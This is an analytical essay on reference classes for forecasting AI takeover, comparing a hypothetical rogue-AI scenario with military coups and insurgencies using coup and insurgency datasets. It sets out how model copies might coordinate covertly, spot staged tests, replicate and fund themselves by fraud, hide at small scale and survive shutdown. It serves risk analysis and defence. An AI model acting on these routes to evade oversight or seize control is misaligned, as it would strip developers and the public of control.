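# Choosing a reference class for AI takeover: coups, insurgencies, conquests, corporate takeovers and invasive species

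## What a reference class is, and why AI takeover could belong to several

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over most of what humans now control, against human wishes. Because nobody has observed one, people who want to judge how likely it is, or how it would unfold, reason from events they consider similar: military coups, guerrilla wars, colonial conquests, hostile bids for companies, and the spread of a foreign species across a continent. These events ended differently and for different reasons, so two people who agree on every fact about AI systems can still make opposite forecasts if one starts from the Spanish conquest of Mexico and the other from a barracks revolt that collapsed overnight.

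### What counts as a takeover

Researchers define AI takeover slightly differently. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the term for cases where AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. That excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves, or where AI has made the world too complex for anyone to steer. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems that egregiously defy their developer's intentions end up with effectively all power, and do not get it through deals with humans that they then honour. "Most of what humans now control" is a lower threshold than "effectively all", and the choice between them affects which precedents count. For example, a rebel army that holds two thirds of a country has won only by the lower threshold.

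Humans could also lose power in more than one sense. Bales distinguishes domination, where AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, where people can no longer secure food, shelter or a decent life, and disenfranchisement, where humans lose their influence over the course of civilisation. A conquered population may suffer all three at once, while managers dismissed by a new owner lose their say over the firm but keep their homes.

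An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. Greenblatt guesses that it would do so about 25% of the time and would kill, in expectation, around half of the people then alive, though he calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees about the shape of the distribution, partly because he thinks humans would fight back. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Both are personal guesses, but both leave considerable room for a takeover that most people survive. Killing everyone is also harder than it may appear. An article in Scientific American argues that even launching all 12,000-plus nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. Controlling those warheads might still help an AI greatly in taking over.

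Failed and temporary seizures of power also need their own categories. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control comes in degrees and at different levels, and reports a proposal by Stix and co-authors to sort losses of control by severity and persistence. Those two measures distinguish both cases from takeovers well enough. A failed attempt never causes a severe loss of control, and a temporary seizure causes one that humans later reverse. Neither is a takeover, but both belong in a count of attempts. There is no agreed length of time that a seizure must last to count as a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of effective human influence with no realistic means of ever restoring it. An AI takeover need not go that far, just as a regime that people overthrow after forty years still held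 power until then.

### Reference classes and analogies

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone groups with a new case to help forecast how the new one will turn out. For example, a car insurer pricing a policy for a new customer cannot know whether she will crash, so it looks up past drivers who resemble her and finds the share who made a claim within a year. Those drivers are the reference class, and the share who claimed is the base rate.

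Forecasters call this the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case, which for the driver would include her eyesight, her route to work and how late she brakes. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a team designing a school curriculum. The team can estimate how long the work will take from the curriculum and the people involved (the inside view) or from how long earlier teams took (the outside view). According to the entry, people also use the two terms for several other contrasts, and some would rather drop them.

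An analogy instead uses one known case, the source, to draw a conclusion about another, the target. Suppose the driver's brother skidded on an icy hill in the same model of car. She may infer that she could skid there too. A difference between source and target is called a disanalogy. It is harmless if her car is just a different colour, but it matters if she has winter tyres and he did not, because tyres affect the cause of the skid.

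An analogy uses one case to explain how another might happen, while a base rate is how often something happens within a class of cases. An insurer can set a fair price without knowing why young men crash more often than their mothers. We can learn a good deal about ice from one driver's accident, but almost nothing about how many drivers skid each winter. Someone who says an AI takeover "would be like a coup" could be making either kind of claim, and the two need different evidence.

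### The reference class problem

Suppose the driver is 22 and lives in a village. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 12 in 100 of the insurer's customers under 25 claim in a given year, and that 4 in 100 of its village customers do. Both rates are correct and she belongs to both groups, but the first rate implies three times the risk of the second.

The obvious remedy is to look only at village drivers under 25. But the insurer may have just three of them on its books, one of whom claimed, and nobody would price a policy on a rate of 33% drawn from three people. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe the same trade-off for life insurance. If the insurer insists that every member of the class be identical to the applicant, the class is empty. Once it admits people who differ from her, it can do so in many ways, and each grouping yields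 its own mortality rate. In their formal version, the problem arises when a case *e* belongs to two classes, *S*₁ and *S*₂, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome *F* has a different frequency in each:

Pr(*F* | *S*₁) ≠ Pr(*F* | *S*₂)

Roth and Tolbert adapt this definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who stated the problem in general terms in 2007. We want to assign a probability to a proposition, but we can classify it in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers had usually treated this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of cases in a class. Hájek argued that other interpretations of probability face it too. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so someone has to decide which cases those are. The logical interpretation measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis,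 and the result depends on which evidence is included. Versions of the propensity view (probability as a physical tendency) and of subjectivism (probability as a person's degree of belief) face their own variants of the problem.

Some versions do escape the problem, but Hájek thinks they give up too much to do so. Take a subjectivist who demands only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent. She may put the driver's risk at 4%, 12% or 60%, provided her other numbers fit. She never has to choose a class, but she can't explain why anyone should price an insurance policy on her number. Hájek calls such positions "no-theory" theories because they leave obscure why probability should guide action.

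Hájek's own response separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what the driver's probability of a claim really is. He dissolves it by treating conditional probability as basic. The driver has one probability of a claim given that she is under 25 and another given that she lives in a village, and there is no further probability to find. The epistemological problem is which of these she or the insurer should act on, and he concedes that this problem remains. Similarly, the probability that an AI takeover attempt succeeds, given that it is a coup, is coherent, but that is not a reason to rely on it.

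Some reference classes are still better than others. Roth and Tolbert retell a story about the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of a Washington club. A white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. She had classed him by race, since most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were. But every attendant wore a uniform, so clothing was a far better guide than race. Someone who knows which features correlate with an outcome can rule out many candidate classes. For AI takeover, though, people disagree about what would decide the outcome.

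Insurers have a second solution that takeover forecasters lack. When two pricing models disagree about many drivers, the next year's claims will show that at least one model is wrong. Roth and Tolbert argue that two equally well-justified models therefore cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of a population, but they say explicitly that this remedy does not extend to a prediction about one individual. A first AI takeover would be a single event, so there would be no yearly claims data to settle the debate when each side answers the other's reference class with one that suits its own conclusion, a habit known as reference class tennis.

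### Three uses of a precedent

How much the problem matters depends on how someone uses a past case. The least demanding use is to explain an idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats the usual analogies for AI as useful entry points, but prefers a comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies because it brings out the stakes for national security. A comparison of this sort only has to help the reader understand the idea, so someone can explain self-copying software by comparing it to rabbits without collecting data on rabbits.

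A precedent can also show that something is possible. On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers the coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover, in which an established system quickly loses control to a powerful actor with other objectives, and the loss is hard to prevent or reverse. Humans carried out the whole of the Chilean coup, but according to the paper, a sufficiently autonomous AI system might one day coordinate something similar from a distance.

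One case is enough to support the first half of that argument, since the Chilean coup happened and growing electoral support did not prevent it. The second half is weaker because Chile's officers commanded soldiers. Nobody there tried to replace that command with remote coordination, so the case can't show whether doing so would work. A past case shows that a similar outcome is possible elsewhere only if the two cases don't differ in a way that affects the cause.

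The most demanding use is to estimate how likely something is. This takes many cases, and it takes the failures along with the successes. If people remember conquests mainly because they succeeded, a list drawn from memory will overstate how often conquerors win; statisticians call this selection on success. It also takes care about the conditioning event, that is, what must already have happened for a case to enter the data. A table of coups usually begins with coups that somebody attempted, so it gives at best the chance of success once an attempt is under way. For a single possible attempt, the quantity that people argue about is a product:

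P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose half of all attempts in some reference class succeeded. The chance of AI takeover would then be 1% if AI systems had a 2% chance of making an attempt, and nearly 50% if an attempt were nearly certain. The historical record only helps estimate how often attempts succeed. The chance of an attempt has to be estimated from other evidence, most likely about how AI systems acquire aims and act on them.

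### One scenario and five questions

Comparisons are easier to test against each other if they all use the same imagined future. In the one used here, an AI developer runs many thousands of copies of one model inside its own systems, where they write code, run experiments and manage other software. The copies share an aim that the developer did not authorise. They have an aim in the sense that they choose actions because those actions promote some outcome, which does not require feelings or consciousness. Over time, some copies start running on servers outside the company. Humans still own the power supply and the hardware, and they still make the laws.

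People disagree about whether anything like this will happen. One reason to take it seriously, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is that developers rely on human evaluators to notice and penalise bad behaviour, and this safeguard breaks down as systems outgrow people's ability to notice or even understand that behaviour. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, and he cites the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who dismisses the existential threat from AI as "preposterously ridiculous". The scenario assumes the unauthorised aim but leaves open how capable the copies are and whether they succeed.

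This short description fits several classes. The copies inside the company are like coup plotters, since they hold positions of trust and have access that outsiders lack. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on developers' internal use of AI, discusses the danger as a coup and names the AI system itself as one possible plotter, helped by how little governments know about what runs inside these firms. The copies on outside servers are more like insurgents, who are weaker than the state and must evade it. If the copies are much more capable than their opponents, the takeover may resemble a colonial conquest. If they gain control by buying assets and making contracts, the closest match may be a corporate takeover. And because software can copy itself into places where nobody has prepared for it, the copies may also resemble an invasive species. Each comparison captures a real feature of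 the scenario, and the facts don't establish which one fits best.

Five questions bring out where the comparisons part ways:

1. Who acts, and from what position? An officer inside the ministry and a fleet offshore face different obstacles.
2. What counts as winning? It may be the capital, the whole territory, 51% of the shares, or a population that keeps itself going.
3. What decides the outcome? The answer also shows which disanalogies matter, since a difference counts only if it touches the cause.
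4. How much warning is there? Defenders who have years can try things that defenders who have a night cannot.
5. How far can people undo the result? A government may return from exile, while a species that has spread across a continent may be there for good.

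## AI takeover as a coup

The developer in the test scenario trusts the AI copies inside its systems much as a government trusts its armed officers. People who compare AI takeover to a coup worry that insiders trusted in this way may turn on those who trusted them.

### What political scientists count as a coup

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an open and illegal move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. The plotters must come from inside the state, so the Tanzanian army's removal of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979 does not count, and neither does a rebel offensive. They must also target the chief executive, which rules out a police mutiny over bad food. A president who seizes extra powers has not staged a coup, because he already holds the office. The definition does not require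 any deaths, and most coups are bloodless.

Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it lets them classify cases like the Soviet coup of 1991, whose leaders deposed President Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, as failures. By this rule, 227 of the 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010 (49.7%) succeeded. The figure may change because Powell and Thyne still update their data. In August 2026, they added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions.

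An AI coup would not necessarily have an even chance of working. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if it holds power for at least seven days, which is far less than most people mean by an AI takeover. They also count only attempts that somebody visibly began, and leave out plots and rumours because the news media often miss them and governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. For example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in October 2000, and Powell and Thyne did not count it as a failed coup. They also would not count a case in which a developer caught its model plotting and shut it down. Plots that people drop because they expect to lose are missing too, which matters if, as *Coups and regimes* hypothesises, expected success strongly affects who tries.

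### Why officers join

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. He compiled a dataset of attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed many people who had lived through coups in Ghana. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which everyone has a reason to do whatever they think the others will do, as a reviewer explains in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Other scholars had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Most of the officers Singh interviewed told him that their politics had little to do with the side they took, according to Orbach (2017) in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. They backed whoever seemed likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

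A simplified calculation shows why expectations matter so much. Let *p* be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. Let *J* be what he loses by joining a coup that fails, and *S* what he loses by staying loyal to a government that falls. He does better by joining if *p* × *S* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *J*, which is the same as:

*p* > *J* / (*J* + *S*)

Suppose failed plotters go to prison for years, while loyalists of a fallen government only lose their jobs, so that *J* is nine times *S*. The officer will then join only if he thinks the coup has more than a 90% chance of succeeding, whether or not he likes the plotters. Since *p* depends on how many other officers he expects to join, the same army could end up almost entirely behind the coup or almost entirely against it.

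Plotters therefore try to raise everyone's estimate at once, which Singh calls "making a fact". They seize the main broadcaster and announce that they have already won and that the army is with them. A false announcement can become true within an hour. Opponents can use the same method. Singh argues that the Soviet plotters of 1991 had much more power than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey, called off an attack on parliament, and soon lost.

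If Singh is right, senior plotters should do better, because other officers will more readily believe a general than a captain who says the army is behind him. Singh does find that the chance of success rises with the rank of the leaders. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) finds a similar contrast in its own data on 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Attempts by "elite officers" succeeded 76.4% of the time and attempts by "combat officers" 29%. Elite officers are those who already belonged to the political leadership, a division that usually but not always follows rank. Colonel Nasser of Egypt led a combat officer coup in 1952, when he was an outsider, and an elite officer coup in 1954, when he sat in the ruling junta.

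The link between rank and success doesn't prove that coups are coordination games. In a review of Singh's *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) points out that senior officers may win simply because they command more force. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950. Orbach, who has studied plots in Germany and Japan, accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it leaves out ideology. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, both sides believed that soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler lived, so once he survived the bomb, the conspirators could not credibly claim that everyone supported them. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to lean towards the rebels until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to put down the revolt.

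These cases limit Singh's account more than they refute it, because the emperor's order also let every officer know what the others would do. But the cases show that plotters can't make just any claim believable. Plotters also find it harder to control the news now. In Turkey in 2016, they seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks.

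### What an AI coup would have in common with a human one

A developer that fears a coup should worry most about the systems it trusts most. Unlike hackers, the copies in the test scenario already have passwords and permission to run programs. It is less clear whether they resemble combat officers or senior officers. They hold no office, and no soldier would knowingly take orders from one, which makes them look like Albrecht and colleagues' combat officers. But they also write code and manage software that the company's leaders rely on, which makes them look like senior officers, who Singh thinks win through their influence over what others believe. Either comparison is defensible, and the success rate in one class is more than two and a half times that in the other, so agreeing to call the event a coup does not settle which reference class to use.

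Coups often need little violence. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* notes that the army used no tanks in Thailand's coup of May 2014. But people in Bangkok knew the army had them. Copies of a language model with no weapons can't make the same implicit threat. They would first need control over weapons or something people fear losing, such as the electricity grid.

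Coups are also fast once they begin. The German conspirators of 1944 were losing supporters by late afternoon on the first day, and the Tokyo revolt lasted about four days. Plotters may prepare for months, but if they hide this well, defenders have only hours or days to respond. A developer would therefore need to decide in advance who may shut the copies down and how staff could tell a real shutdown order from a fake one.

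Coup plotters usually want to rule the country, so they have reason to keep it working. After a coup, civil servants go back to work under a different minister. An AI developer could likewise keep its name, staff and customers while copies of its AI made the important decisions. But if nobody noticed, this would not be a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, which requires a visible move against the person in charge.

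### Chile in 1973 as a precedent

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the Chilean coup as its precedent for sudden AI takeover, and the coup fits some of this well. The officers coordinated in secret and moved quickly. The case also fits Singh's view that popularity doesn't decide coups, since President Allende was overthrown even though the vote for his party had risen from 36% in 1970 to 44% six months before the coup.

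The match is worse for the means and the outcome. The paper classes sudden takeover as the work of a single AI agent, whereas Allende fell because the military turned against him. In the paper's example of a sudden takeover, taken from fiction, a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons, builds drones and causes human extinction. Chile's officers reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands, but they took over a working state and ruled it for 17 years. An AI that planned to kill everyone would not need lasting obedience from anyone, so we can learn little about it from the history of coups.

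Chile's coup also succeeded, whereas slightly more of the coup attempts on record failed than succeeded. Someone who chose the Soviet coup of 1991 instead would have a precedent for a takeover that failed in three days.

Anderson (2016) argues in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* that countries where bloodless coups are normal need a different analysis from countries like Chile, where a successful coup broke with an established democracy. Singh's theory suggests one reason, which is that officers who have seen earlier coups succeed will more easily believe that the next one will. Nobody has seen an AI coup succeed, so the first AI plotters could not draw on that expectation.

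### People who use AI to stage a coup

An "AI coup" can also mean a coup that people carry out using AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI more capable than human experts would make such coups easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could make its models secretly loyal to him, and they could pass that loyalty on to each new generation of models they help build, until some of them run military equipment. Or a few people could keep the best AI systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into armed robots.

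None of these is an AI takeover, since humans end up in charge, but several of the findings apply to AI plotters as well. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could stop other forces from intervening, so control of part of an army's robots might be enough, whether a human or an AI had that control. Hidden loyalties are also hard to detect whether a model serves its developer's chief executive or an aim of its own, and some of the same audits could look for both.

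The arguments about authority and motive are harder to apply to a takeover by AI systems. A president can order his army to buy robots that obey him, and a chief executive can tell engineers what to build. An AI system would have to trick or persuade someone with that authority. The long record of ambitious officers is also weak evidence about whether AI systems would try to seize power.

The remedies also differ. Making AI systems reliably obey their developer would help prevent AI takeover, but it could also help a developer's chief executive stage a coup. Forethought suggests that a coup could lead to AI takeover, because people might seize power using AI systems that only pretend to share their goals, and then lose it to those systems.

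### Whether the copies would act together

Human plotters have to find each other, trust each other and act at the same time. One objection to the coup comparison is that thousands of AI systems would face the same difficulties, and any of them could reveal the plot. If a human plotter approaches 20 colleagues, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting him, the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At that rate, a plot that needed hundreds of recruits would almost certainly leak.

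Copies of one model, however, are not independent. They have the same training, so they will tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If all 20 copies decide identically, there is one 5% risk instead of 20 separate ones, and the chance of silence rises to 95%. A copy might not need to sound out the others, because it could predict their answer from its own. Forethought says that an entire AI workforce could derive from just a few compromised systems. That could give many copies the same loyalty, but it doesn't show that they could carry out a plan together.

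Similarity helps copies of an AI trust each other more than it helps them agree on when to act. A copy fixing a billing system and a copy running an experiment see different things, so either may spot an opportunity that the other misses. To act together, they would need a channel that the developer doesn't read or a signal that they would all recognise. If one copy mistook an ordinary event for the signal, it could expose the rest.

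The similarity between copies of a model also helps defenders. A developer can put one copy in a staged plot and watch what it does, which a government can't do with a colonel. If the copies choose alike, one test is good evidence of how thousands of them would behave, unless the model can tell that it is being tested. Forethought also recommends that governments procure military AI from several providers, which would make AI plotters less alike and give them some of the problems that human plotters have.

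Past coups can't settle this dispute, because none was carried out by copies of a single person. They do support the objection when the plotters are different models with different aims. For copies of one model, experiments testing whether they keep each other's secrets and act on the same cue would provide better evidence.

Even perfectly coordinated copies would need human cooperation for as long as humans ran the power stations and commanded the troops. Those people would be in the position of Singh's officers, but Singh's account, as Sutton points out, assumes that both factions in an army care more about avoiding bloodshed within it than about getting their way. An officer who joins the winning side can usually expect to live under it, whereas people might not expect that from an AI. If they thought they would fare equally badly whether they helped or resisted it, they would lose nothing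 extra by staying loyal, so *S* in the formula would be zero. No estimate of the AI's chances, however high, would then give them a reason to join. The copies would have to make a believable promise of good treatment or hide that the orders came from them.

### Whether an AI coup could be permanent

Rulers who take power in a coup still depend on people who can stop obeying. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and workers can strike. Copies of an AI that had taken over a company, or even a government, would at first depend on people in the same way, because they would need people to repair the cooling systems and deliver the fuel.

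Forethought argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. Once AI systems and robots can do the work of soldiers, officials and labourers, strikes and civil disobedience may no longer be effective, and whoever controls the machines could stay in power indefinitely. Forethought is writing about human rulers, but the argument works at least as well for AI rulers, who would not have to keep the machines loyal to someone else.

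How soon an AI regime could do without human labour depends largely on robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but adds that robots able to match people at every task still need significant technical progress. Until such robots exist in large numbers, an AI coup would share the main weakness of a human one, which is its dependence on other people's labour. After that, the eventual fall of human juntas would give little reason to expect an AI regime to fall, because it would no longer have the weakness that brought them down. The coup comparison is therefore most useful for the period in which AI systems have seized authority but still need human labour.

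### The test scenario as a coup

Applied to the test scenario, the comparison gives these answers to the five questions:

1. The copies inside the company act, using access that the developer gave them. The copies on outside servers are accomplices at most, because they have lost the insider's advantage.
2. The copies win when the people who run the company, the power supply and the armed forces follow their instructions, knowingly or not. They don't need to own the hardware, but control of the company alone would fall well short of AI takeover.
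3. The outcome depends on whether the copies can act at the same moment, and on what staff and officials believe about who is winning. A developer that can quickly and credibly announce that it has the copies under control has a good chance of stopping them, provided it can still reach its own staff.
4. There may be no warning before the copies move, and then only hours or days in which to respond. The best chance to catch them comes earlier, through audits and staged tests.
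5. People can undo the result for as long as the copies need human labour, for example by cutting the power or refusing to repair the servers. If the copies gain enough robots to replace those workers, an AI coup could last far longer than any human one.

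## AI takeover as an insurgency

An insurgency is an organised and usually violent campaign in which a group outside the government tries to take territory or power from it. Unlike coup plotters, who begin with access to the centre of government and hope to finish within days, insurgents begin far weaker than the state. They have to survive first, and many spend years doing little else. Copies of the AI that had left the developer's servers would do most of the fighting in an insurgency, but would be accomplices at most in a coup.

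### How insurgencies have ended

In *How Insurgencies End*, Connable and Libicki (2010) examined 89 insurgencies for the RAND Corporation. Governments won 28 and lost 26, 19 had mixed outcomes, and 16 were ongoing or inconclusive. Connable and Libicki called an outcome mixed if the campaign ended and both sides gained something, as when a government survived but made concessions. They admit that mixed outcomes can be hard to distinguish from government wins, because a government can also make concessions and still win.

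How often insurgents succeed therefore depends on what counts as success. They won 48% of the cases with a clear winner (26 of 54). Across all 73 cases, their success rate is 36% if mixed outcomes count as failures and 62% if they count as successes. The 36% figure best matches AI takeover, because rebels who win a few concessions don't control most of what the government used to control.

*Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) avoids the problem by coding each case as a win for one side or the other. According to RAND, its 71 cases are all the insurgencies that ended worldwide between 1944 and 2010. But *Paths to Victory* describes some of them as poor comparisons for the rest, so the reference class problem arises even among insurgencies.

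Like the coup data, these datasets miss many early failures. Connable and Libicki say most insurgencies fail, and cite an estimate that the Latin American revolts modelled on Cuba's failed so completely that even their names are lost. The 36% is at best the chance of success for a group that has survived its early stage.

Insurgencies that do survive it tend to be long. The median length in Connable and Libicki's data is ten years, and 12 of the 73 that ended had lasted more than twenty. Beaten insurgents usually fade away over years, but a losing government can collapse in months. In the summer of 1958, Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters against a Cuban army of at least 30,000. After he won several well-publicised battles, soldiers and officers deserted in large numbers, and by the end of the year the government had collapsed.

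### Sanctuary and outside support

No one seems to have compared AI takeover with insurgency at length. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, suggests that ideas from counter-insurgency could help people understand populations of AI agents, but he calls this part of his work speculative. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares an escaped AI to a rogue state. North Korea has stolen billions through hacking, and an AI system might fund itself the same way. Research on insurgencies has identified several likely causes of victory and defeat, and each has a rough counterpart in the test scenario.

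Sanctuary is a place where insurgents can rest and reorganise beyond the government's reach. Connable and Libicki find that insurgencies rarely survive without it, but that insurgents with sanctuary win more often only when the host provides it voluntarily. For AI copies, sanctuary would be a server that the developer can't switch off. A copy on a hacked server is safe only until the owner notices, and if a copy rents a server under a false name, the host would probably evict it on learning the truth. Most copies would therefore start with the less useful kind of sanctuary.

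Some hosts might harbor a rogue AI willingly, or be too busy to look for one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that wars between smaller powers make people more likely to deploy AI systems they can't control, in places where others would struggle to detect or stop them. It presents less evidence for this than for other dangers of such wars.

A large model also needs specialised chips, which limits where it can hide. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how to detect AI systems outside human control. They conclude that the best place to look is the few cloud providers whose machines run the most capable models. However, these companies are not the ones now watching for rogue AI, and a copy on its own hardware would leave fewer traces for outsiders to find.

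Insurgents also need money and weapons, often from a foreign state. In Connable and Libicki's data, groups with a state sponsor won twice as often as they lost, while groups whose sponsor withdrew completely lost four times as often as they won. Connable and Libicki warn that this is a correlation, and that a sponsored group may have won anyway.

AI copies could support themselves through online work, fraud or theft, and could pay people to do physical tasks for them. Some of these people might believe they were working for an ordinary company. The copies could be harder to cut off from funding than most insurgents because they wouldn't depend on a single sponsor. But they would still need to buy computing power, and governments can require sellers to check who their customers are.

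### Recruitment by copying

A guerrilla leader has to find, persuade and train recruits, any of whom could be an informer. An AI system that copies itself avoids these problems because each new copy has the same skills and aim as the original, but it needs a machine to run on.

A simple model shows how much depends on the defenders. Suppose each copy has *m* dollars a month left after paying its running costs, and spends it all on new copies, which cost *k* dollars each to set up. Suppose also that defenders find and shut down a share *d* of the copies each month. The number of copies then grows only if:

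*m* / *k* > *d*

Suppose, with invented figures, that each copy of the AI has $1,000 a month to spare and a new copy costs $10,000, so the population grows 10% a month before any shutdowns. If defenders shut down 5% of the copies each month, the population doubles in about 14 months. If they shut down 15%, it halves in about the same time. A modest improvement in defenders' ability to find copies would therefore decide which side benefits from a long campaign.

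All of these numbers would change over time. As copies multiplied, they would compete for the same jobs and the same victims, which would lower *m*. They would also attract more attention, which would raise *d*. Stricter rules on renting servers would raise *k*. But if the copies found a way to run on cheaper hardware, *k* would fall, and the defenders would have to search harder to keep up.

### Information and staying power

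Governments usually have more soldiers than insurgents do, but they need the insurgents' neighbours to tell them whom to arrest. Connable and Libicki find that civilians' willingness to report insurgents usually reflects how well the government is protecting them. For an AI copy, the equivalent of neighbours would be cloud companies, banks and others that had done business with it. They would have less reason than a villager to fear revenge, but they might never realise that their customer was an AI system.

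As in a coup, the similarity between copies would help defenders. Investigators who captured one copy could watch how it chooses servers and look for others that do the same. But the copies might also learn about the investigators. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an online essay about an open war between humans and an AI system, points out that a system able to hack smartphones would constantly know what humans were planning. The government would then lose the advantage it usually gains from informers.

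A government can tire of fighting its enemies even when it knows where they are. After the Tet Offensive of 1968, the yearly number of defectors from the communist side in Vietnam more than doubled, from about 18,000 to over 40,000. Many observers took this as a sign that the United States and South Vietnam were winning. But American support for the war was collapsing, American troops began to leave, and the communists won in 1975.

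The equivalent for AI would be the cost of keeping machines switched off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes responses that range from isolating a few systems to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, the power supply. It distinguishes containing an AI system from eliminating it. A contained system may leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and these copies could start again when people turn the network back on. Similarly, Peru defeated the Shining Path guerrillas in 1992, but they re-emerged about ten years later.

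A country can't do without its networks for ten years. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends securing supplies of food, medicine and power in advance, so that officials would be more willing to order a shutdown. Humanity also has an advantage that the Americans in Vietnam lacked, because it has no home to withdraw to. People who believed that the AI copies threatened them directly would have a strong reason to keep fighting, though they might not persist if the copies seemed only a nuisance.

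### Whether AI systems could sustain themselves

All this assumes that an AI system could run copies of itself on outside servers, pay for the servers and replace any copies it loses. AI researchers call this autonomous replication, or rogue replication when nobody has authorised it. The 2024 AI Alignment Forum post *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* argued that people were neglecting the danger and called for a non-proliferation treaty. A commenter replied that people were too ready to treat replication as a threat in its own right.

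The commenter has a point, since renting a server takes much less skill than defeating an army. But a system that can't keep itself running can't fight a long campaign, so replication is a useful minimum test.

Evidence on whether models pass this test is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI systems escape control. It rated most of these properties, including strategic deception, "weakly plausible", but autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two studies that examined it had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. It also covers only models available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

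Other work suggests that this ability improves as models become more capable. *SOCK* (2025), a test of self-replication, cites earlier findings that AI agents struggled with long tasks, though more capable models completed more of the steps. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities needed to escape and acquire resources on their own, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly. Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of AI systems operating outside human control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but Chassang notes that official reports do not suggest the agents made full copies of themselves.

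The test scenario therefore goes beyond anything researchers have shown. But this is a weak objection to a forecast about future models, because the latest systematic review covers models more than a year old.

### Slow and partial outcomes

If an AI takeover resembles an insurgency, we should expect a long contest with no clear moment of victory for either side. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also says a struggle between humans and rogue AI systems could be long, because power takes time to accrue. During that time, copies of the AI could steal, blackmail and sabotage without governing anyone.

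An insurgency can fight for decades and control territory before it fails, as the Tamil Tigers did in Sri Lanka. They wanted a separate state and began a serious campaign in about 1983. In 2002, the government let them rule a semi-autonomous zone, but by 2009 the army had destroyed their forces. A table of outcomes would list this as a government victory and omit the 26 years of war. Similarly, a forecast that gave only the probability of AI takeover would leave out most of the harm that a failed attempt could do.

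Strength can even hurt insurgents. Connable and Libicki find that the prospect of a rebel military victory sometimes spurs a government into action, as it did in Sri Lanka and Colombia. AI copies that understood this would have a reason to keep their numbers small and look like ordinary online criminals. The public might then never see an event alarming enough to justify an expensive response.

In Connable and Libicki's data, governments became slightly more likely to win as wars went on, although the relationship is weak. This gives little support to the view, often argued by writers on guerrilla war, that time favours insurgents because they need far fewer resources than the state to keep fighting.

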